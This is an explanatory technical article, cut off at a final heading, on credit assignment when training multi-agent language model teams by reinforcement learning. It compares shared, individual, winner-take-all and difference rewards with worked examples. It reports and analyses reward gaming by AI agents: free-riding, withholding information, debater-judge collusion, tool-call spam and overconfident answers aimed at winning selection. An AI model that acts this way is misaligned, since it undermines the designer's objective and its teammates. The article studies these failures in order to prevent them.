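# Team and Individual Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent Language Model Pipelines

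## Teams of language models and the single reward they are trained on

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models, or several copies of one model, work on a task by passing text to one another. Each member, called an agent, has a role such as planning, searching or checking, and the group delivers one result. Developers can train the whole group by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its output. Usually a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores only the final result, and that score is the team reward, G.

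Training then has to turn G into a learning signal for every agent. This step, called credit assignment, determines how much of the team's outcome to attribute to each agent or message. If the signal credits an agent for its teammates' work, training strengthens whatever that agent wrote, whether or not it was useful.

### Four layouts

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) lists six ways to organize such teams and notes that production systems typically combine two or three. Four simple layouts are enough to show the credit assignment problem.

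In a chain, the agents write one after another, and each reads what came before. For a word problem about train times, a planner might list the steps, a solver carry them out, and a checker correct the arithmetic. *COSAC* (2026) used a chain of four small models that answered science questions in turn for one team reward. Some chains loop, as in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), where a coder and a tester take repeated turns on the same piece of code.

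In a routed pool, several agents answer the same mathematics question without seeing one another's work. A router rates the answers and picks one to use, and the grader scores only that answer. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) describes both pools and chains as layers of agents. A pool is a single layer of many agents, and a chain is many layers of one agent each. Agents in the same layer cannot react to each other, but an agent in a later layer can repair or spoil the work it receives.

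An orchestrator divides a job among workers and assembles what they return. For example, to find which of forty companies changed auditors last year, it might give ten companies to each of four workers and merge their findings into a table. According to Zhang, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system to create up to 100 workers. Zhang also describes a project at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of the model Claude built a C compiler in parallel. Moonshot has published the outline of its training method. The Anthropic account describes how the copies worked, but not whether the company trains its models to coordinate.

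In a debate, agents argue over a question and a separate judge answers it. For example, two agents may read the same lease and argue over whether the tenant may sublet, and the judge decides after reading their exchange. The debaters may share a reward if the judge answers correctly, or each may be rewarded for winning, so the choice of reward changes what the agents are doing more visibly in debate than in other layouts.

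### From a score to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by updating the model's weights. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. The process then repeats with the updated model.

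The usual rule for the update is the policy gradient, "policy" being the term for the model's probabilities over what to write next. Training aims to raise the expected score J, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log p(text) ]

R is the score of an attempt, p(text) is the probability that the model gave to that attempt, ∇ log p(text) is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more probable, and E is the average over attempts. For each attempt, the rule moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the score. It can be applied without knowing why the attempt did well.

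Updates computed from raw scores are noisy. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. It makes four attempts and gets two right. If a push toward the right answer counts as positive, the two right attempts push by +1 each and the two wrong ones by 0, so the average push is 0.5. If 0.5 is subtracted from every score before the update is computed, a right attempt pushes by +0.5. A wrong attempt now scores −0.5, which pushes the model away from the wrong answer and so also pushes it by +0.5 toward the right one. The average is still 0.5, but all four attempts now give the same push. The average also depends less on luck. With raw scores, four right answers would have given an average push of 1 and four wrong ones a push of 0, whereas after the subtraction every possible batch gives 0.5.

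The subtracted quantity is called a baseline. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) recounts that REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient method Williams published in 1992, could use a running mean of past scores as its baseline. A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action being scored. Adding the same amount to every score pushes all texts to become more probable, but because probabilities sum to one, these pushes cancel on average.

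What remains after the subtraction estimates the advantage, meaning how much better an action did than a reference level. Shen and colleagues define it exactly as the expected score after taking the action, minus the average expected score from the same starting point. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets the reference level from a second model, often about as large as the first, which learns to predict scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, now the default in much of the work on language model teams. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and computes

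advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the four attempts above, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If three of the four had been right, each right attempt would have received about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. When all attempts score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

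GRPO departs slightly from a standard baseline because it includes each attempt's own score in the group mean. This shrinks the expected step (by a quarter in a group of four) but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger departure because it changes how much each task counts relative to the others.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove the corresponding condition for teams. Subtracting a quantity from G leaves an agent's expected update unchanged if the agent's own output carries no information about that quantity, given what the agent had read before writing. The quantity may depend on what teammates in the same layer wrote. A training signal that meets this condition can only reduce noise, while one that doesn't may change which behavior training favors. What to expect from a reward scheme therefore depends on whether it meets the condition. This applies to schemes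 that train every agent on G (a shared reward), give each agent its own score (an individual reward), or compare G with what the team would have scored otherwise (a difference reward).

### One score, many messages

Suppose a planner and a solver work together on each of the same four attempts. In the first, the plan is sound and the answer is right. In the second, the plan is flawed, but the solver ignores it and gets the right answer. In the third, the plan is sound, but the solver makes a mistake and the answer is wrong. In the fourth, a flawed plan leads to a wrong answer. G is 1, 1, 0 and 0, and if both agents train on G, the planner's four texts receive +1, +1, −1 and −1. Sound plans receive +1 once and −1 once, and so do flawed plans, so this group doesn't teach the planner to prefer sound plans.

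Over many groups the planner still learns, as long as sound plans lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do. The signal is right on average but noisy, because it also depends on the solver's luck. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in practice. They ran each workflow eight times per problem and passed the outcome of each run to every role in it, so agents whose own answers were wrong or cut off were still rewarded whenever the team's final answer was correct.

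Credit assignment gets harder as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which a single agent took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a run that long fails and has only one reward, a wrong step on turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. In a team, the steps also come from several agents.

The scores alone are also not enough to recover the missing information. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two teams can each be right half the time and have lists of scores that look alike, even though the first agent's message determines the outcome in one team and goes unread in the other. Telling the teams apart requires records that pair each score with the messages that led to it, or new runs with a changed message.

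The "agents" in a team may all be one model. Developers often give every role the same weights and a different prompt, so training on one role's text also changes the others. They may instead give each role its own weights, commonly as an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that separate adapters learned faster and usually peaked higher. With models of 1.7 billion parameters, three voters and an aggregator reached 50.9% on mathematics problems with separate adapters and 46.5% with shared weights. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a searcher and a generator, except that the shared model was slightly ahead early on.

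Part of the gap that Zeng and colleagues measured between shared and separate weights came from how they averaged the training updates. They averaged over the tokens of each output, which gave roles that write short verdicts too large a share of the common update. Correcting the shares let shared weights learn as fast as separate ones and reach the same peak accuracy. Separate adapters also lost accuracy after their peak. The choice between shared and separate weights matters for questions about incentives too. When two agents are the same weights under two prompts, it makes little sense to say that one gains at the other's expense, unless training has taught the model to act differently in each role.

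### Trained reward, announced payoff and instruction

Research on language model teams uses words such as "reward" and "incentive" for three different situations.

A trained reward is a score used to update the model, which need not read the score or know that it exists. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs that happen to sit on command, which produces dogs that sit without any dog ever getting a biscuit. *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, concluding that agents trained this way will not come to value reward above all else. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* leaves that possibility open, arguing that training strengthens any pattern of thought that leads to high scores, including pursuit of the score itself and narrow habits that happen to earn it. On any of these accounts, a planner trained on G may simply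 have picked up the habit of writing usable plans.

With an announced payoff, the prompt tells the agent what each choice will earn, and the agent's weights stay fixed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a public goods game of this kind, in which three agents each choose whether to contribute their money or keep it. Contributions are multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and the agents split the proceeds equally. Even at 2.9, an agent gets back only 2.9 / 3, or about 0.97, of each coin it contributes. Each agent therefore always earns more by keeping its money, although all three would earn more if everyone contributed than if no one did.

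The economic theory of incentives describes this situation, provided that the agent tries to maximize the stated payoff, which language models do only loosely. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. Multiplying every payoff by the same constant does not change the incentives, but it substantially changed how much the models cooperated. When no payoff in the prompt exceeded 1, all five cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. The numbers in a prompt evidently affect a model through their associations as text as well as through the incentives they set.

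In the third situation the agents have only an instruction to help the team. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model trade pieces of information that they needed to finish tasks. The instruction was to cooperate and maximize the system's total revenue. The sender neither lost nor gained anything by sending a piece. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks and always shares; the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Announcing a small bonus for each truthful reply raised the results of models that had been withholding information, so adding a payoff to an instruction can change behavior even when agents lose nothing by helping.

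Evidence from one of these situations does not necessarily apply to another. Nobody trained o3 on the revenue of that game, so its poor result is not evidence that training on a shared reward causes withholding. Likewise, a proof that training on some reward moves the weights in the right direction does not show how a model will act when it reads the same rule in its prompt. A developer can also describe the training score in the prompt, in which case both mechanisms operate at once.

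A team reward may encourage three failures: free-riding, sabotage, and collusion. Free-riding is contributing little while receiving the reward that others' work earns, as when a checker approves everything and is rewarded for the solver's correct answers. Sabotage is lowering what teammates achieve, either by acting against them or by refusing to help. Yadav and colleagues use the word for withholding information at no gain to oneself. Collusion is coordination between two or more agents that benefits them or their score at the expense of the designer's objective, as when a debater and a judge settle on a phrase that always wins. Each term suggests a motive, but training on a reward could produce the same behavior in agents that have none.

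### From firms to language models

Economists studied how to credit individuals for a team's result in the 1970s and 1980s, focusing on people who make one product together under an employer who can see the product but not each person's effort. Researchers who built teams of robots and game-playing programs later faced the same problem in training them. Their difference rewards compared the team's score with the score it would have had without one agent's action. A later method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), compared the team's return with the return expected when that agent's action varies and its teammates' actions stay fixed. Other researchers borrowed the Shapley value, an average of an agent's marginal contributions, from cooperative game theory.

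Training teams of language models relies on these same tools but adds new difficulties. An action is now a passage of free text, and an orchestrator can learn to decide how many agents to use, whereas the older methods assumed a fixed team. There is still little work on this setting. Of the 56 core credit assignment methods for language models that Zhang collected up to July 2026, four concern teams of agents.

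## Shared rewards and individual rewards

Under a shared reward, every agent trains on the full team reward G. If the team's answer scores 1, each agent receives 1, whatever it wrote and however many teammates it had. Under an individual reward, agent i trains on a score of its own, Rᵢ. That score may be a grade for its message, a check of its own answer, or a payment that it receives only when the team uses its answer. The two schemes use the same update rule with a different score in front:

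shared: E[ G · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(textᵢ) ]

individual: E[ Rᵢ · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(textᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ(textᵢ) is the probability that agent i assigned to its own text given its input, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's weights only.

### What each update follows

The shared update is the gradient of the team's expected score J with respect to agent i's weights. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities that the agents gave to their own texts and the probabilities of any steps that involve no trained weights. The logarithm of this product is a sum in which agent i's weights appear in only one term, so the gradient of J with respect to those weights is E[ G · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(textᵢ) ], which is the shared update. This holds for every layout and doesn't require working out what agent i contributed. If all agents use the same weights, their updates add up to the gradient for the common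 weights.

This describes a small step taken while the teammates stay as they are. A team can still get stuck where no agent can raise G by changing alone, for instance when raising it requires both a planner and a solver to switch to a better notation.

The noise in a shared reward grows with the size of the team. Suppose n workers each fill in one row of a table, each row has an independent 50% chance of being correct, and the shared reward G is the number of correct rows. A correct row from worker 1 raises G by 1, while chance variation in the other rows changes G with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, which is 1 for a team of five and 5 for a team of 101. The number of runs needed to detect worker 1's effect grows with the square of this standard deviation, so roughly in proportion to team size. Subtracting the average score of a group of runs doesn't reduce this noise, because it removes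 the teammates' average performance but not their luck in each run.

An individual reward trains agent i to increase its own expected payoff, Uᵢ = E[Rᵢ]. This gives the same average update as a shared reward if agent i's text carries no information about the gap between Rᵢ and G, the same condition that makes a baseline harmless. The table example meets this condition because a reward for worker 1's own row leaves out only the other rows, which worker 1 cannot affect. The average update stays the same, and random variation in the teammates' rows no longer affects worker 1's reward. If the workers read one another's rows or compete for a place in the final table, the gap can depend on what worker 1 writes, and the individual reward may then favor different behavior than the shared reward would.

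### Two tests for an agent's reward

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave two tests for any reward that a designer might assign to an agent. One asks whether raising the agent's reward raises the team's. They call a system factored if, for every agent i,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

where gᵢ is the agent's reward, and z and z′ are any two courses of events that start from a difference in agent i alone. The other test asks whether the agent can detect its own effect in its reward. Its measure, learnability, is a ratio: how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own behavior, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes it as how easily a learner can discern the "echo" of its behavior.

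A shared reward is factored by definition, since each agent's reward gᵢ is the team reward G. Its learnability is poor and, as Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, gets worse as the team grows. They also report that a factored system cannot, in general, give every agent a reward that is unaffected by the other agents.

Individual rewards that add up to G can still lead agents to a poor result. Wolpert and colleagues showed this with a version of the bar problem, in which agents decide when to go to a bar that is unpleasant when it is empty or packed. Each week, 168 simulated agents each pick one of seven nights. A night with x visitors is worth x · e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and G is the total over the seven nights. The obvious individual reward splits each night's value equally among its visitors, so that each receives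 e^(−x/6). An agent on a crowded night always does better on a quieter one, so the agents end up spread evenly, about 24 to a night, and every night is overcrowded.

In a typical run, G was 3.25 after 2,000 weeks with the split reward and 6.01 with shared reward. It reached 13.05 with a difference reward, which compares G with what it would be without the agent's visit. Under that reward, six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents with shared reward eventually reached the optimum too, after about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. Shared reward's poor learnability slowed the agents, while the split reward, which is not factored, led them to settle on a bad arrangement.

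The damage came from dividing by a number that the agents' choices affect. Dividing G by a fixed team size only rescales it, which does not change the direction of training unless agents also receive individual penalties.

### Rewarding only the agent whose answer is chosen

In a routed pool, a common individual reward gives G to the agent whose answer the router picked and nothing to the others. These rewards also add up to G. Ben-Gal and Tong call the scheme winner-take-all and illustrate it with two agents. For a given pair of answers, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected score minus the score the team would get if agent 1 were absent and the router had to use agent 2's answer.

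| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Team's expected score | Agent 1's expected pay | Agent 1's contribution | Pay taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are right, the team scores 1 with or without agent 1, so agent 1 adds nothing. The router still uses agent 1's answer in 80% of runs, and agent 1 receives 1 each time, for an average of 0.8. Agent 2 would have earned that 0.8 if agent 1 had been absent.

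When only agent 1 is right, its reward equals its contribution, because agent 2's wrong answer would have received no reward. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the team's reward by 0.8 because its wrong answer displaces a right one. Winner-take-all gives agent 1 a reward of 0, the same as if it had done no harm. In every row, agent 1's reward is its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2.

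Overpayment alone would not distort training, because a constant added to an agent's reward acts as a baseline. The distortion arises when the agent's text affects how much it takes. Since the router picks exactly one answer, the agents' expected payments add up to J, and therefore

∇ᵢUᵢ = ∇ᵢJ − ∇ᵢ(expected pay of all other agents)

The left side is the average winner-take-all update, ∇ᵢJ is the update that would help the team, and the remaining term is the bias. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that winner-take-all is biased by exactly the reward that the agent takes from its competitors.

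Suppose agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and agent 1 can write in a plain style or a confident one. Agent 1 is right 60% of the time in the plain style, and the router picks it half the time. It is right only 50% of the time in the confident style, but the router picks it 80% of the time. Switching to the confident style raises agent 1's expected reward from 0.30 to 0.40 but lowers the team's expected score from 0.75 to 0.58. Winner-take-all training therefore favors the confident style, while shared reward favors the plain one.

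The bias disappears if the router ignores the answers, for example by picking at random, because nothing agent 1 writes can then change what agent 2 earns. More generally, it disappears if an agent's text carries no information about what its competitors can expect to earn. This includes questions that all the competitors are certain to get wrong.

A very good router reduces the harm from the bias but doesn't remove it. If the router always picks a right answer when there is one, and chooses at random between two right ones, an agent can earn more only by being right more often. But on questions that agent 2 always gets right, agent 1 still earns 0.5 on average for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the team scores 1 either way. Winner-take-all therefore uses part of agent 1's training on questions where agent 1 can't improve the team's score.

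The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Ben-Gal and Tong found that winner-take-all ended with worse performance than shared reward in all eight routed systems they studied that were small enough to compute gradients exactly. When they measured the updates of language models answering grade-school mathematics questions, they could not distinguish the bias from chance. With a random router, which removes the bias, agents trained by winner-take-all gained more accuracy on average than those trained on shared reward, whose updates were noisier.

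Ben-Gal and Tong also write that winner-take-all rewards train agents to "want selection", and warn that reward metrics may not reveal the problem. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that the updates favor whatever text raises an agent's expected reward from selection.

### Scores for an agent's own work

Other individual rewards score an agent's output directly, whether or not the team uses it. The simplest is a correctness score. *MarsRL* (2025) gives separate correctness scores to a solver, a verifier that reports errors, and a corrector that writes the final answer. A reference answer determines each score, so a verifier that reports a nonexistent error gets no credit for the corrector's right answer.

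A score based only on whether an agent's answer was right doesn't measure whether its text helped other agents. A solver that gives a correct answer with no explanation gets the same score as one that also shows enough work for the verifier to check it.

A cleaner score does not necessarily produce better agents either. Zeng and colleagues trained a team of voters on the shared reward, then repeated the training, scoring each voter on its own answer. In both cases the voters ended up less accurate than the same model trained alone. The shared reward widened this gap late in training but did not create it.

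*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which no agent can succeed without help from the others. Four copies of a small model each received a private number and could message one another. The team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in ascending order. Teams trained on a shared reward solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself.

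The training records show that the second group failed as more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending altogether. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so sending it did not increase the agent's reward, which also included a small penalty for tokens. An agent can therefore lower the team's score without lowering its own by staying silent, which means the individual reward is not factored.

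The failure occurred even though all four agents had the same weights. The update weighted each agent's text only by that agent's own reward, so it left out the text's effect on the other three agents' rewards. Sharing weights therefore does not replace a shared reward.

In a second task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Jha and colleagues found no significant difference between shared and individual rewards. They attribute this to teammates' reports, which help each agent reach the exit and earn its own reward. This is a better explanation for reading messages than for sending them. The maze agents may also have kept sending reports out of habit, because they started from demonstrations that included messages, whereas the agents with private numbers started without any. Jha and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the maze result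 is weak evidence that individual rewards are safe whenever agents can succeed alone. The gap between 93% and 13% is much harder to attribute to chance, especially because the change in messaging is consistent with it.

A grader can score each message directly on how much it helps its readers, if it can calculate that help. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes this possible in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Each agent sees part of a table that rates four options on five attributes, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. A program calculates the probability each agent should assign to the right option, given the ratings it has seen. The program then adds up −log₂ of this probability over all agents and values a message by how much it lowers the sum. A message that raises the probability from 1/4 to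 1/2 for each of two readers is worth two bits.

An agent earns nothing for repeating a known rating and is penalized for inventing one. When it asks a question, it earns credit for what a truthful reply would be worth. It also receives a score for using what it has learned when it gives its private answers.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models in this way and compared them with models trained in the same environment on the final outcome alone. On seven other collaboration tasks, the models trained on detailed scores did better by an average of about 3 to 3.6 percentage points per task. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from grading messages, because the scores for private answers changed at the same time. The trained models ignored teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3% for the original models, but withheld information about as often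 as before.

This grade measures what a message could teach its readers but not whether the team later answers correctly. It also requires a grader that knows all the relevant facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information.

### Where each scheme works best

Individual rewards work best when agents do separable work and a program can check each part. The reward signal is then easy to compute and stays clear as the team grows. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks with Individual Reward* (2026) found that drones carrying out tasks on a grid learned faster and performed better when rewarded for their own actions than when they shared a reward. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of telling whether any one drone contributed, which grows as drones are added. The gap was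 smaller where rewards were easy to obtain. The agents were not language models, and the comparison included nothing like a private number that only teammates can use.

Shared reward works best when it matters that agents help each other and nobody can specify in advance what that help will look like. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who divide up the work and communicate through a message board. Every token from every agent received the same team advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the team's average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

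The result shows that a common advantage can train teams of nine on tasks lasting several hours, but not that finer credit would have done worse. Zarov and colleagues also had the computing power to average out much of the noise, starting with 200 groups of 16 attempts per update and later using up to 900 groups. A developer who can run only a few dozen attempts per update has more reason to look for a less noisy signal.

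Even this training run included some individual scores. Zarov and colleagues subtracted 0.1 per token from a turn with a malformed tool call and 0.05 per token from a step whose tool call caused an error. Penalties like these depend on whether a call worked, not whether it was needed. They don't encourage an agent to make extra calls, but they may discourage useful calls that are likely to fail.

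A bonus for successful tool calls can lead agents to make redundant calls to collect it. Zhang lists this "tool-spam" as the main risk of rewarding tool use, and padded messages as a risk when a judge grades what agents write to one another. According to Zhang, two training systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, address tool-spam by making the reward for a call depend on both the call's success and the task's outcome.

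## Difference rewards

Designers use a difference reward to keep a shared reward's correct average direction while reducing the noise that teammates add to it. It compares the team reward with what the team would have scored if agent i had acted otherwise:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's removed or replaced)

Removing an action gives a different credit from replacing it. Suppose a team succeeds 60% of the time with no plan, 80% with an average plan from its planner, and 90% with the plan the planner has just written. Removal credit compares the new plan with no plan, giving 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Substitution credit compares it with the planner's average plan, giving 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

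The two credits can differ in sign. If the planner writes a weak plan that gives the team a 70% chance of success, removal credit is +0.1 and substitution credit is −0.1, because the weak plan is better than no plan but worse than the planner's usual plan. A developer deciding whether the planner is worth its cost needs removal credit. For training, only the gap between the good plan and the weak one matters, and that gap is 0.2 under both credits.

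### From Wolpert and Tumer to COMA

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) defined a difference utility as G minus any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own move. Every such reward is factored, meaning that a move that raises the agent's reward also raises G. They compared shared reward to stock options, which align employees with the company but work less well in large companies than in small ones, because employees of large companies can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

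The best-known difference reward is the wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film. It replaces the agent's move with a fixed one chosen by the designer. If the fixed move is to do nothing, the result is removal credit, which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) loosely describes as the change in the team's score if the agent "had never existed". *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that game theorists call the same quantity an agent's marginal contribution.

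Wolpert and Tumer tested three fixed moves as comparisons in the bar problem, where agents choose which nights to go out. The moves were staying at home, attending every night, and spreading the agent's visits evenly over the week, a fictional move that represents its average behavior. All three rewards are factored, so they differ only in how clearly an agent can see its own effect. The average move quickly led the agents to the best possible attendance, and staying at home did nearly as well. Attending every night gave poor results when agents went out once a week but matched the average move when they went out six times, because the two comparisons are then almost the same.

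In theory the best comparison is the expected team reward over the agent's possible moves, given what the others did. Wolpert and Tumer called the resulting reward the aristocrat utility. The expectation depends on how often the agent makes each move, and those frequencies change once the agent starts pursuing the new reward, so the reward no longer fits the agent's behavior. Fixed comparison moves avoid this problem, but the designer has to choose them, which can be hard.

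Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found a way to use the average. Their method, COMA, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the team's return Q from the situation and all the agents' actions. The advantage for agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(all actions) − Σ pᵢ(a) · Q(the others' actions, a)

The sum runs over every action a that agent i could have taken, with each term weighted by the probability pᵢ(a) that the agent gave that action. This is substitution credit, averaged over the agent's own alternatives. COMA recomputes the average at every update, and the average contributes zero to the expected update, so the circularity is harmless.

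Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit and one reward for the whole side. In four scenarios, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles on average. A version that subtracted the expected return for the situation, ignoring the teammates' actions, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. COMA's average was higher in all four, but the 95% intervals overlap in three.

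COMA is the standard example of a counterfactual baseline, and *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as such. Its formula does not apply directly to language models. A StarCraft unit chooses from a short list of actions, so the critic can score all of them, but nobody can list every message a planner might write. Developers have to sample a few alternatives or predict the average score. *Look Back* (2026) does this outside language, with a learned model of the environment, and calls the result a sampled version of COMA's baseline.

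### Why the expected update stays the same

Let B be the comparison that a difference reward subtracts. The expected update for agent i splits into two parts:

E[ (G − B) · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(text) ] = E[ G · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(text) ] − E[ B · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(text) ]

The part with G is the shared-reward update. The part with B is zero if B does not depend on agent i's text, for the following reasons:

1. Fix what agent i had read before writing, and fix the value of B. Since B does not depend on the text, agent i's probabilities over texts are the same whatever B is. B is therefore a constant multiplying the average of ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(text).
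2. That average is the sum, over all possible texts, of pᵢ(text) · ∇ᵢ log pᵢ(text). The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ᵢ pᵢ(text) / pᵢ(text), so each term of the sum reduces to ∇ᵢ pᵢ(text).
3. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum. The probabilities of all texts sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.
4. B times zero is zero, for every value of B and everything agent i might have read.

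Foerster and colleagues proved this for COMA, and Ben-Gal and Tong proved it for layered teams of language models. The earlier planner example illustrates it numerically. Suppose the planner writes the good plan (90% success) and the weak plan (70%) equally often, and that a push toward the good plan counts as positive.

| Training signal | Push after the good plan | Push after the weak plan | Average push |
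|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Removal credit | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Substitution credit | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

All three signals produce the same average update to the planner. Under shared reward, that average is a small difference between large updates in opposite directions, so chance can obscure it over a few samples. Substitution credit produces the same update every time.

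A difference reward that meets the condition therefore does not change what is optimal. Its only possible benefit for training is lower noise, which depends on a good comparison. A common argument for such rewards is that they discourage free-riding. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this argument for removal credit in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, where they train a "Thinker" that reasons about a problem and a "Solver" that answers it. They argue that a Thinker that makes no difference receives 0, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced its text. This is true of a single run, but if the Thinker's text makes no difference to the outcome, the shared-reward updates to its weights also average to zero across runs. Shared reward therefore does not systematically reinforce free-riding, though removal credit can reduce random drift in the Thinker's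 weights.

The comparison doesn't have to be accurate for training either. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that a prediction from an untrained model leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the model does not use agent i's output. A bad prediction only adds noise to the update. But it makes the difference reward a less accurate measure of what the agent contributed, because any error in the prediction carries over into the credit.

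### What breaks the equivalence

The proof fails if the agent's text affects the comparison term B. The B term then no longer vanishes, so training raises G and lowers B. An agent can increase its reward by making the team look worse without it, which is one route to sabotage.

In a chain, a developer can accidentally give no credit to a plan that made the whole answer possible. This can happen if the developer deletes the plan from a finished run and scores the solver's remaining text. The solver wrote that text after reading the plan, so if it copied out the plan's steps, deleting the plan doesn't change the score. The developer has to run the solver again from the question alone, as Li and colleagues do.

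Ben-Gal and Tong found a less obvious case in a routed pool. They estimated whether the teammates' answers were right by counting how many other answers to the same question agreed with them. If the count includes the agent's answers from other attempts in the group, those answers affect the baselines of the attempts that training compares them with. In 40 small systems where they could calculate the effect exactly, the median bias in the gradient was 17% of the true gradient's length, and the largest was 2.1 times that length.

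GRPO's per-group standardization, which divides by the group's standard deviation, also breaks the equivalence. Suppose a good plan raises the team's chance of success from 0 to 1 on one question and from 0.50 to 0.52 on another. With two good plans and two weak ones in each group, the substitution credits are ±0.5 on the first question and ±0.01 on the second. After the division, they are ±1 on both. A question on which the plan hardly matters then counts as much as one on which it decides the outcome, and the division magnifies small errors in the estimated credit to the same scale.

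Standardization can also reverse the noise advantage of difference rewards. Ben-Gal and Tong measured one difference-based signal whose mean squared update was 0.73 times that of shared reward. GRPO's standardization raised that ratio to 1.92, and limiting the length of each update, another routine step, raised it to 1.61. Both steps push updates toward a fixed size, so they enlarge the small updates that a difference reward is supposed to produce. Li and colleagues also shape and normalize removal credit before training on it, so their proof covers the raw credit but not the updates their models received.

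Bonuses break the equivalence whenever the agent's text can influence them. Li and colleagues propose a second method, SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver each rate themselves and the other. The method turns the ratings into a share wᵢ for each agent and can subtract the group's average share. With the default settings, the reward is then

right answer: 1 + 0.2 · (wᵢ − group average)

wrong answer: −1 − 0.2 · (wᵢ − group average)

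A highly rated agent gets more credit for a success and more blame for a failure. The check on the final answer dominates the reward in any single run, but the bonus can still influence training when it is the only part of the reward that varies. If two styles of reasoning lead to right answers equally often, G does not favor either, and the bonus favors the style that earns better ratings in successful runs. Li and colleagues present SEPO as an empirical method, without guarantees.

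### One number per agent

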